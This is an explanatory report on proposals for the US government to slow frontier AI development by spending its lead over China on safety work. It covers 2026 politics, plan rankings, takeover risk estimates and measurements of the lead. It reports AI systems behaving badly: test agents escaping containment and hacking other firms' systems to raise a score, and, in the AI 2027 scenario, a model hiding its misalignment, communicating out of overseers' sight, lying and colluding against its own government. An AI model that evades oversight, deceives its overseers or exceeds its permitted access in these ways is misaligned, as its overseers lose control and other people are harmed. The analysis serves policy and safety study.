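# A National Slowdown of AI Development: One Government Spending Its Lead over Rivals on Safety

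## What does it mean for one government to slow AI from a lead?

A national slowdown of AI development is a policy under which one government makes the AI companies in its territory improve their most capable models more slowly than they could, while no agreement binds its rivals to do the same. The usual candidate is the United States, because most frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, are American, and China, the nearest competitor, trails them. This lead makes the policy conceivable because the government can let rivals catch up part of the way and use those months to make its own country's systems safer. Some writers call this "spending" or "burning" the lead.

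### A twelve-month example

Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese labs would need twelve months to build models as capable as today's best American ones. The US government orders American labs to stop making those models more capable. The labs use their staff and data centres instead to test the existing models, find out why they sometimes misbehave, and correct the misbehaviour. After about a year, the Chinese labs catch up and the time available for this work ends.

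If Washington orders half speed instead of a full stop, the Chinese labs need 24 months to catch up, because the American labs keep advancing. In that time the American labs make the progress that would otherwise have taken them twelve months, so the delay is again twelve months. A milder slowdown spreads the same delay over a longer period. The lead therefore limits the total delay, at least as long as the rival's speed stays the same, and a government that wants to remain somewhat ahead at the end must accept a shorter delay.

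Both orders count as slowdowns. A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in how fast the most capable models improve, and a pause is a slowdown that brings that rate to zero. In 2026 the labs came to prefer the word "pacing". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), used it to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders confirm they have done so.

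The example concerns a lead in models. A country can also lead in compute or in research. Compute is the computing power, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that labs use to train, study and run AI. A country leads in research when its scientists know methods that others don't. These leads can differ in size, and a country can lose them in different ways. It can lose a lead in models overnight, because a trained model is a long list of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies them has the model without having trained it.

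The time is mostly for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. If that work fails on a sufficiently capable system, the fear is that misaligned AI will permanently take control from humans. Takeover risk is the probability of that outcome, which people can estimate but not calculate. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at no more than 10% (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the experts as split between those who say 2–20% and those who say over 90% (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Both were talking about extinction or the end of civilisation, which is not quite the same as a takeover, but the spread gives a fair idea of how much informed people disagree.

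### Why anyone would want this

The main reason is AI research automation, the use of AI to do the research that produces better AI. Labs already use models to write code and help with experiments. If a better model speeds up the next round of research, the model from that round could speed up the following one even more. People at the labs call this loop recursive self-improvement. Each generation of models could then do more damage than the last, while safety work would have less calendar time to prepare for it.

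Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. That share doesn't measure the speed of research, much of which is deciding what to try and waiting for the result. But Amodei claims that AI progress itself has been drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors.

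Automation also speeds up safety research, which could be a reason to worry less but also a reason to want extra time now in particular. One commenter in thezvi's collection used to think slowing down was pointless, but changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents had sped up the best alignment researchers he knew. He wrote that six more months might decide the outcome. Amodei similarly argues that when a public letter first proposed a pause in 2023, models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so there was little to study. Today's models do both, and he believes an extra "year or two" of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He doesn't estimate by how much, so the case for the policy's central benefit rests on expert judgement.

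A government has to be involved because competition can stop labs from slowing down on their own. Suppose two labs would each prefer that both slow down. If one slows alone, it loses customers and researchers to the other, which soon trains the dangerous model anyway, so the world is barely safer. If the other lab slows, the first still does better commercially by carrying on, so both carry on. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's sensible choice leaves both worse off. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the labs want a neutral, government-backed arrangement that would hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

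### Who can slow what

A company can slow only its own work. A government can slow every company under its jurisdiction, which removes the domestic half of the dilemma and leaves the foreign half as it was. Several governments acting by treaty could slow everybody, and then no country would have to spend a lead at all. But each would have to be able to check on the others, and the science of verification is still young, as Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment says in Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*

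A national slowdown requires more political agreement than a company's promise and much less than a treaty with China. Amodei's proposals widen through the same kind of steps, from one company to companies across the democracies to the world.

He also writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. By the arithmetic above, that can be true only if China also slows or something else, such as a chip shortage, holds its labs back. Otherwise every month of delay in the United States shortens the lead by a month. Someone who favours a national slowdown has to accept a smaller lead openly and argue that the safety work is worth it.

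### How it became a public dispute in 2026

For years the people asking for a slowdown were mostly academics and critics of the industry, but this changed over one spring and summer. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, then unreleased, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios, the news led the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for new models. In June the White House took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market for some weeks. Garekar (2026) explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that it had to use export-control law because the country has no safety law specific to AI. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of its GPT-5.6. These measures restricted access to finished models but not how fast the labs developed the next ones.

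On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to get a better score on the test. The economic damage was minimal, but the breach alarmed people in the industry because nobody had told the agents to attack those targets. Amodei later argued that a more capable group of agents, equally misaligned, could have caused a catastrophe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

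A week later, on 28 July, employees of the frontier labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures when thezvi reprinted it and nearly 1,400 by mid-September. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. But only about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff signed, according to a count that thezvi reproduces, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn.

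The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, so that the world would have that option if it came to need it. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, or ask the United States to slow down alone, so signing did not amount to endorsing a national slowdown.

The calls for an immediate slowdown came in September. Amodei published his essay on Saturday the 12th. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators and asked Washington for an antitrust waiver, so that competitors could coordinate on safety without breaking competition law. Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match the commitment. Elon Musk, who runs the lab xAI, also agreed, and Garekar also lists Demis Hassabis of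 Google DeepMind and, more tentatively, Satya Nadella of Microsoft among those who did.

President Trump turned them down within a day. Speaking to reporters in Ireland, he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings, accepted that some guardrails were possible, and said he wanted to keep the American lead over China because "whoever wins AI, wins", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also suggested winning would help to deal with the risks. This is close to the opposite of spending the lead, because in Trump's view the lead protects the country and using it up makes the country less safe. That argument applies to dangers that come from China, but it doesn't obviously apply to a misaligned American model, which would be just as misaligned if the United States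 were five years ahead.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, gave the other standard reason on the same Sunday, saying that under a moratorium "China will overlap us." *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reports that he also said the companies could halt their work whenever they liked, and that they did not agree among themselves on what the guardrails should be. The second point has some force. Anton Leicht, Singer's co-author, said two days later that the industry had yet to settle whether "paced" development means a limit on capabilities, on compute or on the share of resources that goes into new models. House Democrats took the other side, and their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for "decisive action now so that we can slow down".

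Explaining the refusal on 21 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the labs wanted the government as a "liability shield" and "can slow down any time they want to". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, had already told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and to stop pretending they needed permission. He suspected that fear of lawsuits partly explained their sudden caution.

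The motive may be mixed, but that doesn't tell us whether the danger is real. Each lab is free to slow down by itself, though the prisoner's dilemma means it would fall behind and achieve almost nothing. An agreement to slow together would help, but the labs fear antitrust law. Leicht thinks that if even one major developer stays out, almost all of the risk remains.

### US policy in December 2026

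The United States is not slowing AI development, and no federal rule requires its labs to do so. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which later reports list under its parent company, SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on safety practices, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls, and as a decision to stay with self-regulation. At the same event, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026), which if anything speeds development up.

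A White House task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. It adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed the first dates with them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so the July incident has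 evidently influenced them. A lab could keep all these pledges and still train its next model as fast as before. The pledges are also voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out.

Bessent said in early October that the United States would propose a shared warning system for AI incidents to China (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). This would be a smaller step than a joint slowdown.

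Domestic politics may be shifting. AI was a major issue in the November midterm campaign, though much of the anger was about data centres' demands on farmland, water and electricity rather than about AI escaping human control. The Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. The publication Transformer judged in November that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Any such bill would still need Trump's signature.

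## Where does a national slowdown sit among AI safety plans, and what does it promise?

People who write AI safety plans tend to sort them by political will, meaning how much governments and companies would have to want safety for each plan to happen. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorted five plans this way, A to E, in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). The national slowdown is his Plan B.

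### Greenblatt's five plans

Under Plan A, which needs the most will, countries cooperate closely, AI capability rises slowly and under control, and safety researchers get about ten years. Plan B lacks that cooperation, but the US government secures one to three years of lead time for focused safety work. Plan C needs only a leading company that cares about the problem and spends its own lead of two to nine months on it. The company then quickly hands over the management of further AI development to AI systems. Greenblatt expects this handoff to be "janky".

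In Plan D, a small team inside the company gets a limited amount of compute. It tries to get useful safety research out of the models and to prepare a handoff that has some chance of being safe. In Plan E, almost nobody is making an effort, and the best remaining option is to build political will.

Much of the increase from months in Plan C to years in Plan B probably comes from slowing more companies. A company's nearest competitor is often American too, but a government that slows all its companies at once can use their longer lead over China.

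Greenblatt also estimates the takeover risk under each plan, including 7% for Plan A, about 45% for Plan D and 75% for Plan E. Plan B lies between A and D, so a government that moved its companies from D to B would lower the risk from about 45%, but not as far as 7%.

Each of these figures is the risk conditional on the world following that plan. The overall risk is the sum of each plan's risk multiplied by the chance that the world follows it. If a political campaign moved ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, Greenblatt's figures imply that the overall risk would fall by 0.10 × (45 − 7), or 3.8 percentage points. A campaign for Plan B would reduce the risk less for each point it moved, but it might move more points because Plan B doesn't require China's consent.

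That calculation probably overstates the plan's effect, because it attributes the whole difference to the plan. A world whose governments cooperate for ten years probably has other advantages, such as clearer warnings or more competent officials, that would lower the risk under any plan.

Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. He wrote in October 2025, before the White House had taken any model off the market or the heads of the labs had asked for a slowdown. A national slowdown may seem more likely now than it did then.

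### The same letters, different plans

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, uses the same letters slightly differently. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Nick Marsh on the project's blog, describes an early version of the project's Plan B. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) The United States first builds a capabilities lead of at least a year. It then builds the "maximum controllable AGIs", the most capable systems that humans can still control. At that point it stops pushing capabilities and uses those systems to automate alignment research until the lead runs out. Throughout, it coordinates with AI projects that are willing and sabotages those that are not, including Chinese ones.

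So a government following this plan would let AI development move quickly before slowing it, and might not order a slowdown today. Waiting could make each month of the lead more useful, because AI systems could then do the safety research. If they did as much alignment research each month as humans do in a year, a twelve-month lead would yield twelve years' worth. But these systems would be close to the dangerous level, and nobody would yet know whether to trust them. The plan therefore depends heavily on the systems being controllable and on stopping at the right level of capability.

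Marsh presents Plan B as a distant second best. He or she describes takeover, whether by AI or by humans using it, as "at least half as likely" under Plan A as under Plan B. The wording is loose, but Marsh evidently means that Plan A, an international deal, would at least halve the risk. Marsh also thought Plans C and D were the most likely to happen and Plan A the least likely.

The AI Futures Project then changed the letters it gives its plans in its next large scenario, *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) summed it up that day as a proposal to slow everything down. *AI 2040* recommends a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at practically everything, from 2030 to 2040. In this scenario, Plan C is burning the lead, and Plan B is burning the lead while also fighting China. Zvi (cited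 earlier as thezvi) lists the new names in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The table compares the three schemes, with a dash where a scheme has no separate name for an option.

| What happens | Greenblatt | Marsh | *AI 2040*, as Zvi lists it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries agree to slow down | Plan A | Plan A | Plan A |
| The US government spends its lead | Plan B | — | Plan C |
| The US government spends its lead and sabotages rivals | — | Plan B | Plan B |
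| One company spends its lead | Plan C | Plan C | — |
| Companies race, with small safety efforts | Plan D | Plan D | Plan D |
| Almost no safety effort | Plan E | — | — |
| Everyone shuts down AI development | — | — | Plan S |

Greenblatt's Plan B and the new Plan C describe much the same policy, but they differ in how much time they would give to safety work. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote *AI 2040*, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that guardrails under Plan C could delay AI development by no more than a few months, because otherwise China would win. Plan B has one to three years, at least four times as long.

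### Government projects that race

The idea of using a lead as a safety margin predates these rankings. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a set of essays called *Situational Awareness* that a healthy lead over China would give the United States time to get safety right. If a rival were close behind, he argued, nobody would be able to stop and fix a problem. He wanted the government to take over AI development to protect that lead. As the policy essay *Radical Optionality* summarises his proposal, the government would eventually bar private companies from working on transformative AI and run an "AGI Manhattan Project" instead.

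*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) turned this and similar proposals into a scenario called the "US National Project". Barnett and Scher work on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In their scenario, the US government takes more and more control of American AI development, by merging the labs or backing one of them, and tries to keep powerful AI away from rivals. It then races to superintelligence, which it could use to gain a decisive advantage over every other country.

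They list seven ways this could fail, roughly in the order they would arise. The lead may be too small, or dangerous capabilities may spread to terrorists and hostile states. Other countries may go to war over the project. There may be too little compute, or the methods may stop working. The AI may be misaligned. Even a successful project may not produce the decisive advantage, for instance if superintelligence cannot defeat nuclear deterrence. Finally, someone may use the AI to seize power, or fear of that may keep the government from using it at all.

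Barnett and Scher then rate four scenarios on four risks, in words rather than percentages. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high for both the National Project and a "Light-Touch" world like that of 2025. Compared with the Light-Touch world, the National Project lowers the risk of misuse from high to low but raises the risks of war and of a lasting bad regime from medium to high. They prefer a worldwide halt, which they rate as low on every risk except a lasting bad regime, which they rate as medium. In the fourth scenario, countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage, and they rate the risk of losing control as medium and the risk of war as high.

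Their National Project speeds up AI development, so those ratings don't assess a national slowdown. One of their main objections is that the project would rush, leaving little time for caution and making problems harder to notice. A government that spent its lead on safety would partly address that objection. They say misalignment could happen either because the hurried project fails even though alignment turns out to be easy, or because alignment is hard and humanity fails at it. Extra time clearly helps in the first case, but in the second it helps only if alignment takes a few more years rather than a few more decades.

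Barnett and Scher also see some use in centralisation, since a government could slow or stop developers more easily if it had fewer of them to coordinate. But slower progress doesn't remove the dangers of war and of a power grab, which come from one country trying to get far ahead of everyone else.

### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

The most detailed story of a developer using its lead for safety is one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a work of fiction that Kokotajlo and colleagues released in April 2025 and meant to be plausible at each step. By the autumn of 2027, an American company called OpenBrain is a few months ahead of a Chinese rival, DeepCent. Hundreds of thousands of copies of OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, do most of the company's research. Its safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is misaligned and has been hiding it. The news leaks and alarms the public, and a committee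 of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using the model.

In one ending the committee carries on, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other the committee votes to slow down. It leaves Agent-4 running at first, but cuts the shared memory through which the copies have been communicating in a form people cannot read, so they have to write to each other in English. With the copies easier to watch and to question separately, the safety team catches the model lying. The company then shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to an older, weaker model, giving up most of the lead.

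The government makes up for this by using emergency powers to move other American companies' compute to OpenBrain. Outside researchers join the alignment team, and together they train a new series of models that reason in plain language, which is less efficient but lets people check their reasoning. Each model helps build a more capable one, and within months the company has a superintelligence that does what its overseers want.

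DeepCent has not slowed down, and its superintelligence is misaligned. The American and Chinese systems negotiate, and the Chinese one betrays its government in return for a share of the future. Humans survive, but a few Americans control the most powerful system in the world. 80,000 Hours describes the two endings of *AI 2027* as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power, so even the better ending does little to recommend a slowdown.

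The story is still useful as a list of what has to go right. The safety team has to find the evidence while the model is still weak enough to shut down. Officials have to believe the evidence and give up their best model with a rival just behind. The replacement method has to work almost at the first attempt, because the team has only months to try it. If Agent-4 had hidden its aims a little better, there would have been no slowdown. Zvi calls the reset "more like a hail mary pass" than a plan, referring to the long, desperate throw at the end of an American football game. That seems fair for a lead of a few months. With a two-year lead, the team could have recovered from a failed first attempt.

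### Are one to three years enough?

Kokotajlo is less hopeful than Amodei about what an extra year or two would achieve, and thinks alignment will probably take more than a year. In the 80,000 Hours interview he explains that the worst failures may be invisible. A model that knows it is misaligned, and knows that its developers would correct it, has a reason to behave well until they no longer can. Engineers usually find a fault, repair it and try again, but the first visible fault in such a model might come too late for that.

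Kokotajlo also expects delays to accumulate. Labs may change their basic methods several times on the way to superintelligence, and each time they may have to stop, reassess and repeat some training. Safe methods may also be slower than unsafe ones. He doubts that even a decade would be enough if humans did all the research. But he finds it plausible that the work could be finished in a few years if labs first built human-level AI researchers that were actually aligned, and ran a billion of them at a hundred times human speed. On this view, Plan B's one to three years are enough only if labs build trustworthy AI researchers early in that period.

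Nate Soares, of MIRI, doubts that this shortcut works. According to Zvi, he wrote in response to *AI 2040* that humans working with AIs on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. He suspects that the right answer is to back away from building superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and that people would press on regardless. The plan he was criticising allows a decade, so his objection is stronger against a plan that allows two years. Barnett and Scher write that making alignment work may take decades of dedicated effort, and that the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap.

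The disagreement over whether a slowdown would give labs enough time is a matter of degree, because extra time can make failure less likely even if failure remains the most likely outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that labs would have three months for the critical alignment work without a slowdown and 27 months with one. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that three months would be enough and a 45% chance that 27 months would be, then by their estimate the slowdown cuts the chance of failure from 80% to 55%. That is a large gain, though the plan would still probably fail. The gain of 25 percentage points is the probability that the work needs more than three months but no more than 27.

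People who think the work takes decades put almost no probability in that range, and so do people who think it is nearly finished. The promise of a national slowdown is greatest for those in between. (The sum leaves out any new dangers that the policy creates, such as conflict with China.)

A worldwide halt has the better safety case, since it can last as long as the safety work takes, but it isn't politically feasible at present. Barnett and Scher, who advocate a halt, wrote in 2025 that there was too little consensus or political will for one, and asked governments mainly to build the capacity to halt later. *AI 2040* is sympathetic to a shutdown but expects it to be unstable and hard to win support for, according to Zvi. It gives its own preferred deal, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening.

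A national slowdown could also come before a deal. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he now wished the scenario had begun this way, with the United States regulating at home and then inviting China to match it. But Marsh points out that a deal gets harder to verify with every year of delay, because there are more chips to account for and China makes more of them itself.

### Where the risk figures come from

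There has never been an AI takeover, and no government has used a lead in AI to work on safety, so forecasters have no past cases to base their estimates on. Instead, they imagine the world under a given plan, think through what could go wrong and put a number on the risk.

Such estimates can change a lot without any new test of the plan. Greenblatt put the takeover risk under Plan A at 7% in October 2025. By July 2026, his figure for *AI 2040* was about 19%, while his figure for Plan D stayed at about 45%, so the estimated benefit of moving from Plan D to Plan A fell from 38 percentage points to 26. Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A, which the 80,000 Hours page compares to Russian roulette. These Plan A figures assume ten years and a treaty, and anyone who accepts them should expect a higher risk with only one to three years and no treaty.

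The figures also don't all describe the same event, so their average would have no clear meaning. Greenblatt estimates the risk that AI takes over, Marsh's comparison also covers people who use AI to seize power, and Kokotajlo refers to catastrophe in general.

Some of these forecasters have a track record. Zvi notes that Greenblatt came second among 413 entrants in a contest to forecast AI progress in 2025. That is a good reason to listen to him on how fast models will improve, but much weaker evidence that he is right about takeover, because he has had no results there to learn from.

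Greenblatt and Marsh do agree that an international deal is safer than a national plan, and that a national plan is safer than leaving the matter to the companies. Their agreement is some evidence for this ranking, but weaker evidence than if they had no ties to each other, because Greenblatt helped write *AI 2040* and Marsh worked closely with the same team for months.

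## How large is the US lead over China?

Plan B assumes that the US government has a lead of one to three years to use on safety. The lead in models is probably shorter, since most estimates from 2026 put the best American models about four to nine months ahead of China's. The lead in compute is larger, perhaps several years, but it gives the government time only if labs can use the extra chips to speed up research.

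### Measuring the lead in models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It defines China's lag on a given day as the time since the best US model last scored no higher than the current best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and was never shorter than four. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

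Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by four months on average. This is a reasonable stand-in for the US lead over China, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a lag twice as long. In April it tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, and judged it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, choosing the values that best fit all the test results. It assumes that a model solves a task with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty and rises with ability. It then compares how the abilities of the best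 American and Chinese models have grown over time. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, should solve it more than nine times in ten.

These lags look backward, to the time when American models were as good as Chinese models are now. A government planning a slowdown needs to look forward and ask how long Chinese labs will take to reach today's American level. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, worked out both for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. By a preliminary score on Epoch's index, K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, looking backward. But if Moonshot's models kept improving at their past rate, the company would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview only in late December 2026, 8.6 months after Anthropic announced it. On the trend for Chinese models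 as a whole, the wait would be 11 months. (Both projections assume that Chinese labs would keep their pace if American labs slowed down, which they might not.)

Epoch AI's figures also suggest that open models would take longer than the backward-looking lag to reach the best models' current score. The open models that were four months behind were 8 points behind on the index, and Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, open models would need about seven months to gain 8 points.

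### Did China catch up in mid-2026?

Many people thought so that July. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Zhipu, had already topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model does programming tasks by itself. Moonshot then reported results for K3 on 35 benchmarks, where it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. Alibaba also previewed Qwen3.8 Max and claimed that only Fable 5 was better, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max*.

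Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted K3 with the lead of six to twelve months that had comforted American policymakers. Chow wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026) that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks".

Other reports gave the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited Bloomberg Intelligence, which had measured 9% a month earlier. By October the gap was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state-owned newspaper. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index had already described the gap as "effectively closed" in April, with Anthropic's top model 2.7% ahead. None of these percentages converts directly into months. If two models score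 97 and 94 on a test, the gap is about 3% whether the weaker one needs a month or two years to catch up.

Results from outside tests were more mixed. K3 beat every other model, including Fable 5, at making attractive web pages. It came third on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, where scaling01 estimated it was only 1.5 months behind. But agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of that index. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

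The largest differences were in hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI also gave the models 41 known flaws in browser software to exploit. In about 20 cases, the best American models gained full control over what the software ran, while K3 never did.

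*On Kimi K3*, a LessWrong post, adds that K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. So K3 looks more like steady progress than a leap to the front. The post also warns that K3 does better on benchmarks than in practical use.

Better evidence suggests that the gap has narrowed gradually. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading open models were four to seven months behind on hacking in 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap may now be widening again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs.

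### Copied models and unreleased models

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, could make Chinese models look better than they are. A distilled model may do well on familiar kinds of question and badly on new ones. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, although analysts say distillation isn't the only explanation for the companies' progress.

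DeepSeek V4's results fit the suspicion. It scored 90% on a public set of very hard science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96%. But it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a programming test that CAISI kept private, and 46% to 79% on a mostly private set of abstract puzzles. The benchmarks DeepSeek selected implied a lag of about two months, a quarter of CAISI's estimate.

But a lab can also tune its models to well-known tests without copying anyone, and easy tests hide differences because every strong model scores near the top. The blogger gleech suggests that Chinese models may generalise less well to unfamiliar tasks. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (beren, 2026) argues that distillation helps labs start training a model to reason but is far from the main reason for Chinese progress. Whatever the cause, CAISI's figure of eight months is probably more accurate than DeepSeek's two, because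 CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and included some that DeepSeek could not have trained on.

American labs also withhold their strongest models from the public for a while. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The public got a model of similar strength, Fable 5, only in June. scaling01 is not certain that the February version was as good as the later one, but if it was, a comparison of publicly available models in early June understated the American lead by more than three months.

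China may have hidden models too. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warns that the United States might not discover major Chinese advances until one or two years after they happen. That is a guess about how Beijing would behave, whereas the dates for Mythos come from Anthropic. So on present evidence, public scores are more likely to understate the American lead than to overstate it.

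### The lead in compute

Estimates of the US advantage in compute range between about three to one and ten to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States roughly ten times China's capacity, although a chart in the same article shows shares of 77% and 12%, which is closer to six to one. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, puts the ratio at nine to one. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15%, or five to one. The lowest estimate is from CSIS, which projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, or about three to one.

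CSIS gets a low ratio mainly because it counts chips without adjusting for how powerful each one is. Most of the Chinese chips in its total are either models that Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules or Huawei's own, which are less capable than the best American ones. RAND estimates that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's best chips to replace 100,000 of a leading Nvidia chip. If every American chip were worth three Chinese ones, CSIS's ratio would become 9.3 to one, almost the same as Parrack's. The match is partly luck, since many American chips are older and the two estimates are for different dates, but it means the estimates don't necessarily conflict.

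The estimates also differ in what they leave out. CSIS excludes smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it understates what China can use. The illegal supply can be large. According to RAND, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about three million chip components for Huawei through a proxy company, in breach of export rules. These components provided as much computing power as a million of Nvidia's restricted H100 chips.

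National totals also exaggerate the advantage of any one lab. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, making its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. In Parrack's figures, research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, because not all research can be split into experiments that run in parallel.

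China could narrow that gap by concentrating its chips. In the AI Futures Project's forecast, China puts two-thirds of its compute into one project. That project has 10% of the world's compute and the leading American company has 15–20%, an American advantage of at most two to one. CSIS also argues that China needs only one lab with enough chips to keep up, and that it could already match what were then the largest American training runs.

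Chinese compute currently seems to be spread more thinly than American compute. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American labs and dozens of strong Chinese ones. The smaller Chinese labs have far fewer resources. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

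### Talent, energy and deployment

China may already lead in some of the other things that AI development needs. It graduates twice as many PhDs in science and engineering as the United States, although American labs also recruit from the rest of the world. Rogelberg (2026) reports from Stanford's AI Index that China also publishes more AI research, files more patents and installs more industrial robots. But the same index lists 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026).

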